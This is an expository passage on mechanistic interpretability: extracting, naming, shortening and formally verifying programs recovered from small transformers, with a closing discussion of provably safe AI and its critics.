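Decompiled software resembles an extracted program more closely. A compiler usually discards variable names when it turns source code into machine instructions, so a decompiler makes up names such as `a1` and `v5`. Researchers have trained models to suggest better ones.

In a 2025 paper, *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested one such tool, DIRTY, with 40 people who had experience in reverse engineering, 30 of them students. The participants answered two questions about each of four functions from real software. For each function, they saw either the decompiler's plain output or a version with names and types from DIRTY, chosen at random.

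The study found no significant benefit from the suggested names. People who saw them were slightly less likely to answer correctly and took 26 seconds longer on average, but both differences could have been due to chance. Participants still clearly preferred the suggested names.

Wrong names did mislead people in one case. The code was a function that visits every node of a tree and calls a second function on each. Participants had to match its three arguments to their purposes: the tree, the function to call and some extra information. DIRTY named the extra information `cmp`, a common abbreviation for a comparison function, and named the function argument `e`. Nearly half of the people who saw these names answered incorrectly, while almost everyone who saw the plain output was right. Many who avoided the mistake said they had looked at how the code used each argument. Across the study, people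 who answered incorrectly also tended to trust the suggested types more.

This is a reason to be careful about adding descriptive names to extracted programs. The name `attn_0_3_outputs` is uninformative but not misleading. A reader who saw the name `previous_word_is_preposition` might never check whether the group contains "Saturday".

People may also learn from choosing names themselves. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 novice and 24 expert reverse engineers. Each analyzed two programs of more than 400 lines without running them, with help from a language model on only one. They then wrote explanations, which the researchers scored from 0 to 8.

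People who recovered more names, types and comments by hand tended to score higher. The number that the language model added directly had no such relationship with their scores. This may be because a person has to understand a variable to work out a good name for it, but not to accept a suggestion. Or people who already understand a program may find it easier to name things.

The language models did help novices, who gained understanding almost twice as fast with them, measured in points per minute. Experts improved very little. The models were particularly good at recognizing standard algorithms. They gave suitable names to 85% of the functions that implemented one, compared with 66% for people. On other functions they got 57% right and people got 65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The participants used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best available,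 so current models would probably do better. Extracted programs might still be difficult for them, because many of the heads and tables don't implement anything with a standard name.

### Describing a language model's parts in words

Researchers also use language models to describe the parts of other neural networks. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such descriptions are accurate enough to replace part of Pythia 160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters.

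Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder to imitate one of Pythia's feed-forward layers. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which only 32 could be active at a time. They gave one language model texts that activated each feature, and it wrote a one-sentence explanation of what the feature responds to. A second model, Llama 3 8B, used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would respond to a new piece of text. They then replaced the transcoder's real values with these predictions and ran the rest of Pythia as usual.

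If the explanations captured what the features do, Pythia should have predicted the next token about as well as before. The researchers measured this with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability. Pythia's original loss was 3.19 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for the correct token.

| Change to the layer | Resulting loss |
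|---|---|
| None | 3.19 nats |
| Transcoder with its real feature values | Like Pythia after 25% of its training data |
| All feature values predicted from explanations | Like Pythia after 10–15% of its training data |
| Output set to zero | About the same as with predicted values |

The explanations were therefore hardly better than removing the layer. The main problem was that they were too vague about when a feature should be inactive. When a feature was inactive, the second model correctly predicted this only about 80% of the time. It therefore wrongly predicted that roughly 6,500 of the 32,768 features were active, compared with the 32 that really were. Even at 99%, it would have wrongly predicted over 300 active features.

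Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by adjusting the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. The results in the table include this adjustment. Without it, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. But the adjustment also removed many correct predictions.

A poor result could mean that an explanation was wrong, or that Llama 3 8B failed to apply a good one. When the researchers based the adjustment on the same texts they used for testing, they got better results than removing the layer, so the explanations did contain some useful information. Stronger models might write and apply explanations more accurately. Still, a one-sentence description can seem convincing next to a few examples but be much too imprecise to replace the feature.

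### Helpful labels and true labels

A label's accuracy doesn't determine whether it helps a reader. "Copies the previous token" usefully describes the first head in the two-head program, even though the head does something else at position 9. "Returns 13 for these two pairs" is completely true of the bracket table, but it doesn't help a reader who hasn't noticed that the pairs are mismatched.

The two qualities need different tests. To find out whether labels help, researchers have to give some people the labels and others the plain code, then compare how well they do on a task. Asking people what they prefer isn't enough. Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues liked the suggested names even though the names didn't measurably help them. On one function, they did better with the suggestions but often complained that the suggested types made the function harder to understand.

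People can test whether a label is true by using it to predict what the component does on new inputs, including inputs where the component should do nothing. Paulo and Belrose also put the predictions back into the network and measured the whole model's loss. Their test accounts for some errors mattering more than others, but it can miss a false label on a feature that rarely affects the output.

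The first test is much easier to apply to a Transformer Program, because each component has a limited number of possible inputs. Four kinds of bracket form only 16 pairs, so a person can check in a minute whether the table returns 13 for every mismatch and for nothing else. The bracket program's first head copies the previous symbol at every position except position 0, which has no previous symbol, so a few extra words make the label exact. For V03, a person would have to go through the group and note every word that isn't a preposition. If there are many such exceptions, an exact label would be little shorter than a list of all the words in the group.

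## Making the program shorter

A shorter program gives the reader fewer variables to name and fewer steps to follow. Some methods of shortening extracted programs preserve every output. Others change some outputs and can shorten a program much more, but the result only approximates the network.

### Removing code that can't matter

Friedman and colleagues shorten their Python programs automatically, by analyzing the code without running it. Merging the branches for query values that share a key shortens some heads much more than others. In the bracket-checking program, the head that looks for an earlier mismatch needs two branches instead of 16. The head that copies the previous symbol barely gets shorter, because nearly every position needs a different key.

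Lookup tables can shrink further. In the double histogram table described earlier, only nine of the 81 combinations of counts can occur. The code lists two of these and leaves the other seven to the default. The converter also deletes branches that can never run, such as code for a symbol that never appears in the input.

Together, these techniques shortened the best program for each task by between half and nine-tenths:

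| Task | Lines before | Lines after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Check one kind of bracket (Dyck-1) | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Check two kinds of bracket (Dyck-2) | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

The counts include the library functions that the programs use, and a formatter limited each line to 88 characters.

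The bracket programs shrank the most, probably because their variables have 16 possible values instead of 8, so their tables have more entries to merge. Even after shortening, the program for one kind of bracket is longer than the program for two kinds, although its task is easier. Its network had eight attention heads per layer, while the network for two kinds had four. The frequency-ranking program is about as long as the Sort program, but it gets only 76% of output symbols right, compared with more than 99% for Sort. The length of an extracted program is therefore a poor measure of the task's difficulty or the program's accuracy.

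These techniques also leave every head and table in place, since the classifier uses all of their outputs. A reader has less text to read but just as many components to understand. The shorter text is sometimes a little harder to follow. In the bracket program's lookup table, the value 7 appears only as the default, so to find out when the table returns 7, a reader has to work out which pairs the other branches don't cover.

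### Searching for a smaller program

A more ambitious approach is to look for a different program that gives the same answers. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, do this for C-RASP, a RASP dialect built around counting. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, and each rule produces a number or a true-or-false value at every position. Four rules are enough to check whether square brackets are balanced:

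1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Record a violation if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
4. Accept the string if there have been no violations and the two counts are equal.

In the string "[]][", both counts end at 2, but there is a violation at the third symbol, so the program rejects the string.

To find a smaller program, the researchers' software repeatedly makes a random change to one rule and scores the result on example strings. Each wrong answer adds a penalty of 1,000 points and each element of the program's syntax adds 100, so the search favors programs that are correct and small. It sometimes accepts a worse program, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. A separate tool then checks whether the new program accepts exactly the same strings as the original, whatever their length. If the tool finds a string on which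 they differ, it adds that string to the examples and the search resumes. For balanced brackets, this took 21 rounds and a little over a minute. The method succeeded within its five-minute limit for 15 of 18 languages (sets of strings that follow some rule).

Jiang and colleagues don't report the programs' lengths before and after the search, so it is unclear how much the search shortened them. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible program. It started from existing C-RASP programs, and the researchers know of no way to extract one from a trained transformer.

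Such a search, if applied to an extracted program, would preserve the network's answers but not necessarily its steps. For example, it might replace the Sort program's collection of heuristics with a simple counting method that the network doesn't use. The new program would sort well but would be a misleading explanation of the network.

### Why the D-RASP translation is so long

Bakalova and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, a transformer of the same type as GPT-2, an early language model, has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. They also show how to calculate this program from the transformer's weights. The program's variables are enough to reconstruct the network's residual stream after each layer, so the translation preserves the network's intermediate steps too.

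The assumption concerns layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position before a component reads them. It subtracts their mean x̄ and divides by roughly their standard deviation σ, then applies learned weights γ and β:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) × γ + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The theorem applies if the network computes the same outputs with a simpler formula, in which a constant γ′ replaces both γ and the division:

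(x − x̄) × γ′ + β

The simpler formula is linear, which matters because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier components, and the translation has to follow each one separately. Multiplying the sum by a constant is the same as multiplying each contribution by it, but σ depends on all the contributions together, so changing one would rescale the others.

Ordinary training doesn't make the two formulas equivalent, so the researchers adjust γ′ to fit and accept the network if its predictions stay the same on at least 90% of inputs. The theorem describes an exact conversion, but the programs in the experiments are approximations even before anyone shortens them.

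The program is long because it has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. Each head in an ordinary transformer can copy a mixture of everything in the residual stream, so the program needs a new version of every existing variable for every head. With four heads, the original two variables become ten. The researchers also split each feed-forward layer into parts that read one variable each, which doubles the ten to twenty. Each further layer also multiplies the total by ten.

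The number of lines grows even faster. Each head can compare any variable (as the query) with any other (as the key), and the program uses one line for each such pair. For networks with four heads per layer, the researchers' formula gives these lengths:

| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Nearly all the lines in the four-layer program come from the last layer, where four heads each compare 2,000 variables with 2,000 variables. A Transformer Program has far fewer variables because each head reads only one variable for each purpose and adds one new variable. With four layers of four heads and no feed-forward layers, it would have 18 variables.

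### From 16 million lines to three

Most of these routes barely affect the output. To find the ones that matter, Bakalova and colleagues use causal pruning, which removes parts of the program and measures how much the predictions change. They attach an adjustable gate to each part and train the gates to keep the program's predictions close to the network's while closing as many gates as possible. Closing a gate replaces that part's contribution with a constant. The researchers remove large groups of lines first and expand only what is left, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

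They also try to replace the learned numbers in the remaining lines with standard operations from a library. For example, if a head's matrix mostly matches each symbol with copies of itself, the operation `k == q` may replace it. `k == q-1` matches each position with the one before it. Another standard operation sets the largest number in a list to 1 and the rest to 0. If no standard matrix works, the researchers adjust the learned one to contain mostly zeros and whole numbers.

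A one-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a sequence translated into 56 lines of code, and a four-layer network for the same task translated into 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to the same three steps: calculate each symbol's share of the input, turn the shares into scores, and convert the scores into a prediction. The researchers then trained ten one-layer networks from different random starting points. All ten led to the same program, even though pruning had left the networks with seven different patterns of connections.

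The reduction from 16 million lines is less impressive than it sounds, because the original figure depends on the number of layers and heads, not the task. The result is still useful because it shows that a four-layer network can solve this task in the same simple way as a one-layer network.

For each network, the researchers keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. This criterion is strict in one respect, because an input is a match only if the program and the network agree at every position that counts towards training. If the task is to copy 100 symbols, one different symbol makes the whole input a mismatch.

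But the program may also differ from the network on one input in ten, so pruning can remove any behavior that rarely affects the output. For the counting model that failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, a pruned program could leave out the cause of all 42 failures and still have a match accuracy of 99.99%. The pruned program might be better for learning roughly how a network solves its task, but finding rare failures would require the full one.

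### Networks that resist shortening

Causal pruning doesn't always work. Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network "length-generalizes" if it gets at least 90% of the longest inputs right. In the main experiments, on tasks such as sorting and copying, the method produced a short program from every network that length-generalized and from no others. On formal languages, the networks for 14 of 17 languages length-generalized, and the method worked for nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

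The researchers conclude that networks that don't generalize to longer inputs probably rely on tangled heuristics for which no short D-RASP program exists. They see the failures as a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method. Their conclusion fits an earlier conjecture that transformers learn to handle longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. The researchers also tried pruning the difficult networks without simplifying layer normalization, and most still needed a large share of their connections.

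Many of the failures may instead be due to layer normalization and the way the researchers tested for a match. They count a network as a failure if the simpler normalization formula changes its predictions on too many inputs. Such a failure shows that the division in layer normalization matters to the network, but the network could still be following a simple algorithm that uses it.

The bracket languages are a good reason to take this possibility seriously. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve levels deep, but not three. The depth-three network got every test input right at every length, so it had learned something general. Changing the limit in the depth-four program from 4 to 3 would also give a short program for the task. The failure doesn't show whether the network uses a messier method or a simple one that the translation can't capture.

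The test is also harder to pass for networks that don't generalize to longer inputs, because the program has to reproduce their mistakes on those inputs. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones, and required the program to match the network only on short inputs. Three then led to short programs. For the other three, simplifying layer normalization still changed nearly all the predictions.

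Some networks also led to short programs without length-generalizing. The researchers trained ten networks on a task that interleaves three sequences of bits and asks for the most common bit in each. None length-generalized, but two led to short programs. The overall pattern seems real, and a short program is some evidence that a network will cope with longer inputs. But failing to find a short program is weak evidence that the network has no simple algorithm, because the method can miss one. The researchers think this is uncommon.

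### Fitting formulas to the parts

The Discrete Transformer takes approximation further by replacing each feed-forward component with a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea from MIPS, a 2024 method for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. MIPS first approximates the memory with whole numbers, then searches for formulas that describe how it changes. This doesn't work for quantities that vary continuously, such as the height of a falling object, but the Discrete Transformer can handle them because its variables are decimal numbers.

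One of the published programs computes parity: given a sequence of bits, it should output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If *a* is the current bit and *b* the previous one, the program calculates

*p* = 3.57(*a* − 0.41)(*b* − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56*p* + 0.17*a* + 0.10*b* + 0.07*b*

The previous bit appears twice in the second line because two attention heads both copy it. Multiplying out the brackets gives *p* = 3.57*ab* − 1.46*a* − 1.46*b* − 0.01. Substituting this into the second line gives

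output = 0.99(*a* + *b*) − 2.00*ab* + 0.006

Zhang and colleagues simplify this to *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is an exact formula for parity. The two versions give nearly the same results:

| Bits | Printed program | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| One 1 and one 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Both 1 | −0.014 | 0 |

The simplification drops the 0.006 and changes 0.99 to 1. These differences probably arise because the researchers rounded the numbers to two decimals when they printed the program. They report a typical error of about 0.000001 for the full program, but the printed version is off by about 0.008. So the simplified formula is probably an almost perfect description of what the network computes for this task.

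The shorter program describes less completely how the network computes its output. Someone who saw only *a* + *b* − 2*ab* wouldn't know that two heads do the same job, or that the network subtracts 0.41 from each bit before multiplying and then corrects the result. The simplification is meant to leave out these details, and most readers would be glad not to see them. But a person who wanted to edit the network, or to find out what would happen if one of the heads failed, would need them.

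The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They failed on these four:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulate magnetic dynamics | 0.02 |
| Divide a binary number by 3 | 0.67 |
| Check whether parentheses are balanced | 0.98 |
| Add binary numbers | 0.99 |

The networks' own errors were about as large at the end of training, so they had probably not learned these tasks fully, and the formulas were not the main problem. MIPS also failed on the first three tasks but succeeded at binary addition. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks from the original benchmark, such as recognizing palindromes, if their software couldn't express the rule as a formula of fixed size. The results show that the method can recover short formulas where they exist, but not how often a network's task has one.

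### What a line can hold

The line counts in this section are hard to compare because lines hold very different amounts of information. In the 300-line Sort program, about ten lines of code for one head's matching rule specify which symbol to look for at each of eight positions. Bakalova and colleagues also extracted a program that sorts lists of numbers from a network with a vocabulary of 150 numbers. The first line of that program contains a matrix with an entry for every pair of numbers, or at least 22,500 decimals.

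The program for brackets nested up to four deep has only four lines, but the second applies a small neural network that no standard operation could replace. The researchers looked at the network's outputs for 11 sample inputs and found that it compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are still open. This explanation is clear and convincing, but it comes from the researchers' analysis and isn't written in the program.

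A large matrix isn't necessarily hard to understand. In a heat map of the sorting matrix, the highest values are for numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the head attends most to the next number in order. A person can grasp this pattern much faster than 22,500 unrelated decimals. The pattern makes the matrix understandable, but the program would have the same number of lines without it.

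How a program is written matters too. Jiang and colleagues give the four-rule program for balanced brackets near the start of their report and a ten-rule program for the same task in an appendix. Both compare the same two counts, but the longer one names more of the intermediate results, and many readers would find it no harder to follow.

A larger network usually produces a longer program for the same task. When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the Discrete Transformer, the resulting programs ranged from 22 to 123 lines, though all of them essentially computed the sum of the last two numbers, *xₜ* + *xₜ₋₁*. The extra lines came mostly from components that duplicated one another, and the researchers could remove many of them by penalizing unnecessary output weights during training.

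### Short proofs as a test of understanding

The amount of work an explanation saves might be a better measure of its brevity than the number of lines it takes. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. They wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The obvious way is to run the network on every input, but a network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, for example, has almost 17 million possible inputs.

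Someone who understands how a network works can shorten a proof about its accuracy. If an attention head always favors larger numbers, for instance, the proof can deal with many inputs at once instead of checking each one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should keep the calculation short and bring this minimum close to the true accuracy.

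Judging an explanation by both the length of the proof it supports and the strength of the resulting guarantee avoids the main problems with preferring short descriptions. A short but false explanation won't support a strong guarantee, because the proof has to hold for the actual weights. A complete table of answers supports a perfect guarantee, but producing and checking it takes as much work as running the network on every input. An explanation does well on both measures only if it is accurate and captures some pattern that many inputs share. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs and that more faithful explanations lead to stronger guarantees.

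However, the method doesn't measure whether a person understands anything. A computer could find a short proof that no one can follow, and a proof about accuracy may not explain why the network makes a particular mistake. Gross and colleagues write that their proofs didn't produce any qualitatively new insights, and they made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about what the attention head writes to the output. They studied only one-layer networks without feed-forward layers or layer normalization, and these networks are simpler than most of the others in this section.

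Brevity is also a poor guide to how a network calculates when several short descriptions give the same answers. For two bits, (*a* − *b*)² equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and is slightly shorter. But the network in the parity example multiplies the two bits, as the longer formula does, and never squares their difference.

The largest obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is "compounding structureless errors". A trained network follows a neat pattern only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern of their own. Suppose that 100 parts can each be off by up to 0.01. Many of these errors will probably cancel out, but unless the proof accounts for each one individually, it has to allow for all of them adding up to a total error of 1. The researchers suggest that guarantees about typical behavior might be easier to obtain than worst-case guarantees. Causal pruning already makes a similar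 compromise by discarding small contributions and then testing the program on a random sample of inputs.

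## Checking the code by machine instead of reading it

Software can examine a program that is too long or tangled for a person to follow. It can pause the program at any line, list what each part reads, run it on every possible input, or search for an input that makes the program break a stated rule. Friedman and colleagues suggested automatic analysis as future work in 2023. Checks against a rule can now show that some small programs are always right, even though nobody has worked out how they reach all of their answers.

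### Debuggers and tallies

Friedman and colleagues used the debugger of an ordinary code editor to find the two heads in the 300-line Sort program that carry symbols between early and late positions. They ran the program on a test input one step at a time, left comments beside the lines, and found that a second-layer head copies values produced by a first-layer head. Each head's code is only a few lines long, but a reader has to follow a value from one head to the other to see the pattern.

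A debugger, like the traces of single answers discussed earlier, is limited to showing one run at a time. A script can tally what the heads read across the whole program without running it. For this analysis, Friedman and colleagues trained a program with three layers of eight heads for each of their seven algorithmic tasks, 168 heads in all. In the later layers, the heads that copy values still mostly used positions as their keys, but they were more likely than first-layer heads to copy an earlier head's output. Heads that count relied less on positions and more on tokens and the outputs of other components.

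The tally shows that the programs are more than collections of one-step rules, because they build on their own intermediate results, but it doesn't show what any of those results are for.

### Asking a solver for a wrong answer

Neither tool can establish that a program is correct. For that, someone first has to state what a correct answer is. Lee and colleagues used an existing framework called Transformer Program Verification, which relies on Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. For the program that counts how often each symbol occurs, a check of all inputs with seven symbols goes roughly like this:

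1. Seven unknowns, x₁ to x₇, stand for the input. Each can be any of six symbols, and a start symbol comes before them.
2. The framework adds conditions that describe the program. If a head counts matching symbols, for example, its output at position *i* must equal the number of positions *j* where xⱼ = xᵢ. Further conditions cover the lookup tables and the classifier's sums, and the answer yᵢ must be the label with the highest total.
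3. The framework adds the opposite of the rule: at one or more positions, yᵢ differs from the number of times xᵢ really occurs.
4. Z3 searches for values that satisfy all of these conditions. If it finds some, they are a candidate for an input that the program gets wrong.
5. The researchers' software runs the extracted Python program on the candidate. A wrong answer confirms the failure. If the answer is right, the software excludes the candidate and the search resumes, up to twenty times.

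If Z3 proves that no values satisfy the conditions, no input of that length breaks the rule. If Z3 runs out of time or the software reaches the limit of twenty, the check is inconclusive.

If the conditions describe the program wrongly, the solver may report a failure that doesn't exist, and the replay in Python will expose it. But the solver may also report no failures when some exist, and the replay can't catch that mistake because there is no candidate to replay. Running the program on every input avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate description of the program.

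The framework takes its conditions from the hard network's weights, not from the Python code. The solver therefore works because the network is discrete, and it would work just as well without the code. The code is used for the replay, and a person can look in it for the cause of a confirmed failure.

Lee and colleagues found wrong answers in their selected programs for six of nine tasks, even after trying to improve the training. A program that reverses sequences gets 99.79% of test sequences completely right, but it turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Their best addition program calculates 19 + 22 as 31.

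### Repairing the counting program

The counting program had a perfect test score, but the search turned up an input of seven 4s that the program labels 6. The program cannot answer 7 because it takes its possible answers from the column headings of the classifier's weight file, which run only from 1 to 6.

The file has no column for 7 because no training example required one. Only one in 46,656 random seven-symbol sequences repeats a single symbol throughout, so a training set of fewer than 20,000 examples can easily contain none. The test set was randomly sampled in the same way and contained none either. The solver's rule covered these sequences because it was based on the definition of the task, not the training labels.

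The 42 failures that Lee and colleagues found by running a separate model on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols fell into a clear pattern:

| Most frequent symbol occurs | Inputs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five times | 335,700 | 0 |
| Six times | 216 | 36 |
| Seven times | 6 | 6 |

A random sample of 2,000 of these inputs would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. The missing label can account for at most six of those failures, since 6 was already one of the possible answers.

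The researchers then changed the training data so that about 45% of the examples had large counts. In most of those, one symbol filled the whole sequence. They retrained the entire network from five random starting points, and each of the five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

Reading the code explained the failure on seven 4s, but running every input revealed the failures on six. The fix corrected both kinds of failure because it targeted large counts in general, and nobody had to read the retrained programs to know that it had worked.

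### One sorter out of thirty

The same remedy didn't work for sorting. A check of the initial program found that it changes six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s, so it fails on repeated symbols as the counting program did. The domain is smaller, with 19,530 inputs of one to six symbols. Lee and colleagues trained five models with the original data and five with each of six new mixtures, then ran every model on every input:

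| Training data | Fewest failures | Most failures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random data | 4 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% with large counts | 31 | 262 | 101.4 |
| 30% with large counts | 16 | 579 | 229.8 |
| 45% with large counts | 33 | 76 | 47.8 |
| 30% resembling remaining failures | 13 | 67 | 33.6 |
| Varied base, 30% difficult cases | 0 | 68 | 15.0 |
| Varied base, 50% difficult cases | 1 | 22 | 11.6 |

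With the 45% mixture, all five models learned to handle six copies of the same symbol, but the mixture caused more failures on other inputs than it removed. The researchers' analysis suggested that repeated difficult examples had displaced other inputs, so they kept a varied base of random examples without duplicates and added difficult cases to it. One of the five models trained this way made no mistakes. When they increased the share of difficult cases to 50%, the model with the same random starting point as that one failed on 14 inputs.

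One success in 30 attempts is poor evidence for a training method, but it is good evidence about the successful model if that model answered every possible input correctly. The best of 30 scores on a test sample may be partly luck. Checking every input rules out this kind of luck, so people can search through as many bad models as they like and keep the good one.

The sorting experiments also show that a list of failures may reveal little about their cause. Lee and colleagues knew exactly which inputs each model got wrong, but most of their changes to the data made the average result worse. They didn't trace the sorting programs' code as they had for counting, and they don't report how the perfect sorter's method differs from that of the model with 68 failures.

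### What the checks cost

The double histogram program took the solver longest to check. Inputs of total length seven (six symbols and a start symbol) took 5,923 seconds, or about 100 minutes. At length eight, the solver hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no failures. The program's training data also included sequences one symbol longer, which neither check covered.

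There are only 46,656 inputs at length seven, so the solver spent about an eighth of a second per input. It seems to have saved little or no work compared with trying every input, even though solvers are meant to rule out many inputs at once. Lee and colleagues caution that the timing comes from one program and one way of writing the conditions, so a better encoding might be much faster.

Trying every input soon becomes impossible too. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of inputs by six. For 20 symbols there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ inputs, which would take more than a century to test at a million per second. The program that labels names in news text has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it has 10¹²⁰ possible 30-word inputs.

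Any check of longer inputs therefore needs a pattern that covers many of them at once. The work on compact proofs in the previous section found the same thing, and its patterns came from people who had studied the network. If a program has no such pattern, a machine may have to try every input.

### Every length at once

Some programs have a structure that lets a proof cover inputs of any length. Jiang and colleagues check C-RASP programs, the counting programs described earlier, by translating them into Lustre, a language for software that processes an endless stream of values. For example, a Lustre program can count opening brackets by taking the previous count and adding 1 if the current symbol is an opening bracket. The verification tool Kind 2 can then try to show that if a property holds at one position, it also holds at the next. If Kind 2 succeeds, and the property holds at the first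 position, then the property holds for inputs of every length.

When Jiang and colleagues searched for a smaller bracket program, these checks took about 42 seconds in all. They also tried a looser rule that requires a program to fit a set of examples and accept only strings that a given specification allows. For 11 of 18 languages, they found within five minutes a program that passed this check. No tool can succeed every time, because no general method can decide even whether a C-RASP program accepts any strings.

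This kind of proof doesn't carry over directly to Transformer Programs. Their position variable has a fixed number of values and their tables a fixed number of entries, so they aren't defined for inputs beyond a certain length. Checking every input up to that length would cover everything such a program can do.

Jiang and colleagues also define the "interpretability" of C-RASP programs as software's ability to analyze them automatically. Under this definition, a program could be interpretable even if no person could follow it. Automatic analysis is a reasonable goal, but Friedman and colleagues meant something different when they called their programs easy to interpret.

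### Proof in place of understanding

Some researchers argue that people don't need to understand a program if a machine can prove that it behaves properly. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro apply this to very capable AI. As Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, present it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. However intelligent an AI system is, it can't prove something false.
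2. Proofs can be extremely hard to find, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But checking one is quick and simple. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.
3. People can therefore let an AI system write both a program and the proof that it meets a specification, as long as they write the specification and control the checker.
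4. They can then rely on the program without understanding either the program or the proof.

Tegmark says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that the AI system, the tool it builds and the proof may all be "way too long for any human to be able to comprehend", but that a person can easily understand the checker.

In this plan, neural networks are used to discover algorithms. Tegmark and Omohundro think that networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that ordinary software could run the algorithms they learn just as efficiently. They expect the inner workings of language models to be too messy to verify easily, so they want other AI systems to turn what a network has learned into code. In a small example from Tegmark's talk, he and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers, and an automatic method turned it into Python. They then used Dafny, a language for verifying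 programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones much longer than any in the training data.

If this argument is right, much of the dispute about extracted programs matters less, because no one would have to read their arbitrary variable names and thousands of lines of tables. The five repaired counting models support the argument on a small scale. Anyone can rely on their answers for inputs of up to seven symbols, even though the only published explanation of how one of them works covers a single input.

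The forecast behind the argument has also held up. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro noted that AI could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one Metamath test, and expected rapid progress. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results. Finding proofs is less of a bottleneck than it was, so it matters more whether people can say what they want proved.

Transformer Programs give less support to their claim that replacing a network with code loses nothing. Once training had made its choices discrete, the addition network described earlier was 34 points less accurate than its soft version had been at its peak. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts more generally that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

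### Stating the rule

If a machine proves that a program meets its specification, people need to understand the specification instead of the program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal, in which a verifier has to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, objects on similar grounds that this hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality and that the specification captures what people care about.

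Even a simple task can have a faulty specification. For ranking symbols by frequency, Lee and colleagues gave the solver a rule that each symbol must appear and the counts must never increase from one symbol to the next. The rule left out how to break ties. For the input 0, 1, 1, 2, the right answer is 1, 0, 2, but 1, 2, 0 also satisfies the rule. The omission did no harm, because the programs broke even this weaker rule, and Lee and colleagues point out that satisfying it wouldn't have proved a program correct. But if a program had passed, anyone who trusted the verdict without reading the rule would have been misled.

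Moving the problem from the program to its specification can still be progress. The rule for ranking symbols takes two sentences, while the programs take more than 2,000 lines, so a person is much more likely to notice a missing tie-break in the rule than a faulty weight in the program. Ammann (2025) argues similarly in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that many people can inspect an explicit specification, and that AI tools can look for gaps in it by generating surprising cases that it allows. Ammann adds that most other approaches to AI safety also have to bridge the gap between what people intend and what they specify.

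The difficulty is greater for language. Nobody can write a formal rule for when a word in a news report names a place, because this depends on what the sentence means. The nearest substitute is to compare the program's output with labels people have given to particular sentences, which is just testing on a sample again. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the harder example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so it isn't clear what a rule against misinformation would forbid.

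Ammann replies that a specification can be much narrower than a full account of what people want, and might only list states that a system must never enter. For the program that labels names, one rule could be to never label a comma as a person. A solver might be able to prove that the program follows this rule, but the proof would cover very little of what makes a label correct. One reader of Ammann's post complains that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed domains without natural language when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when discussing its importance.

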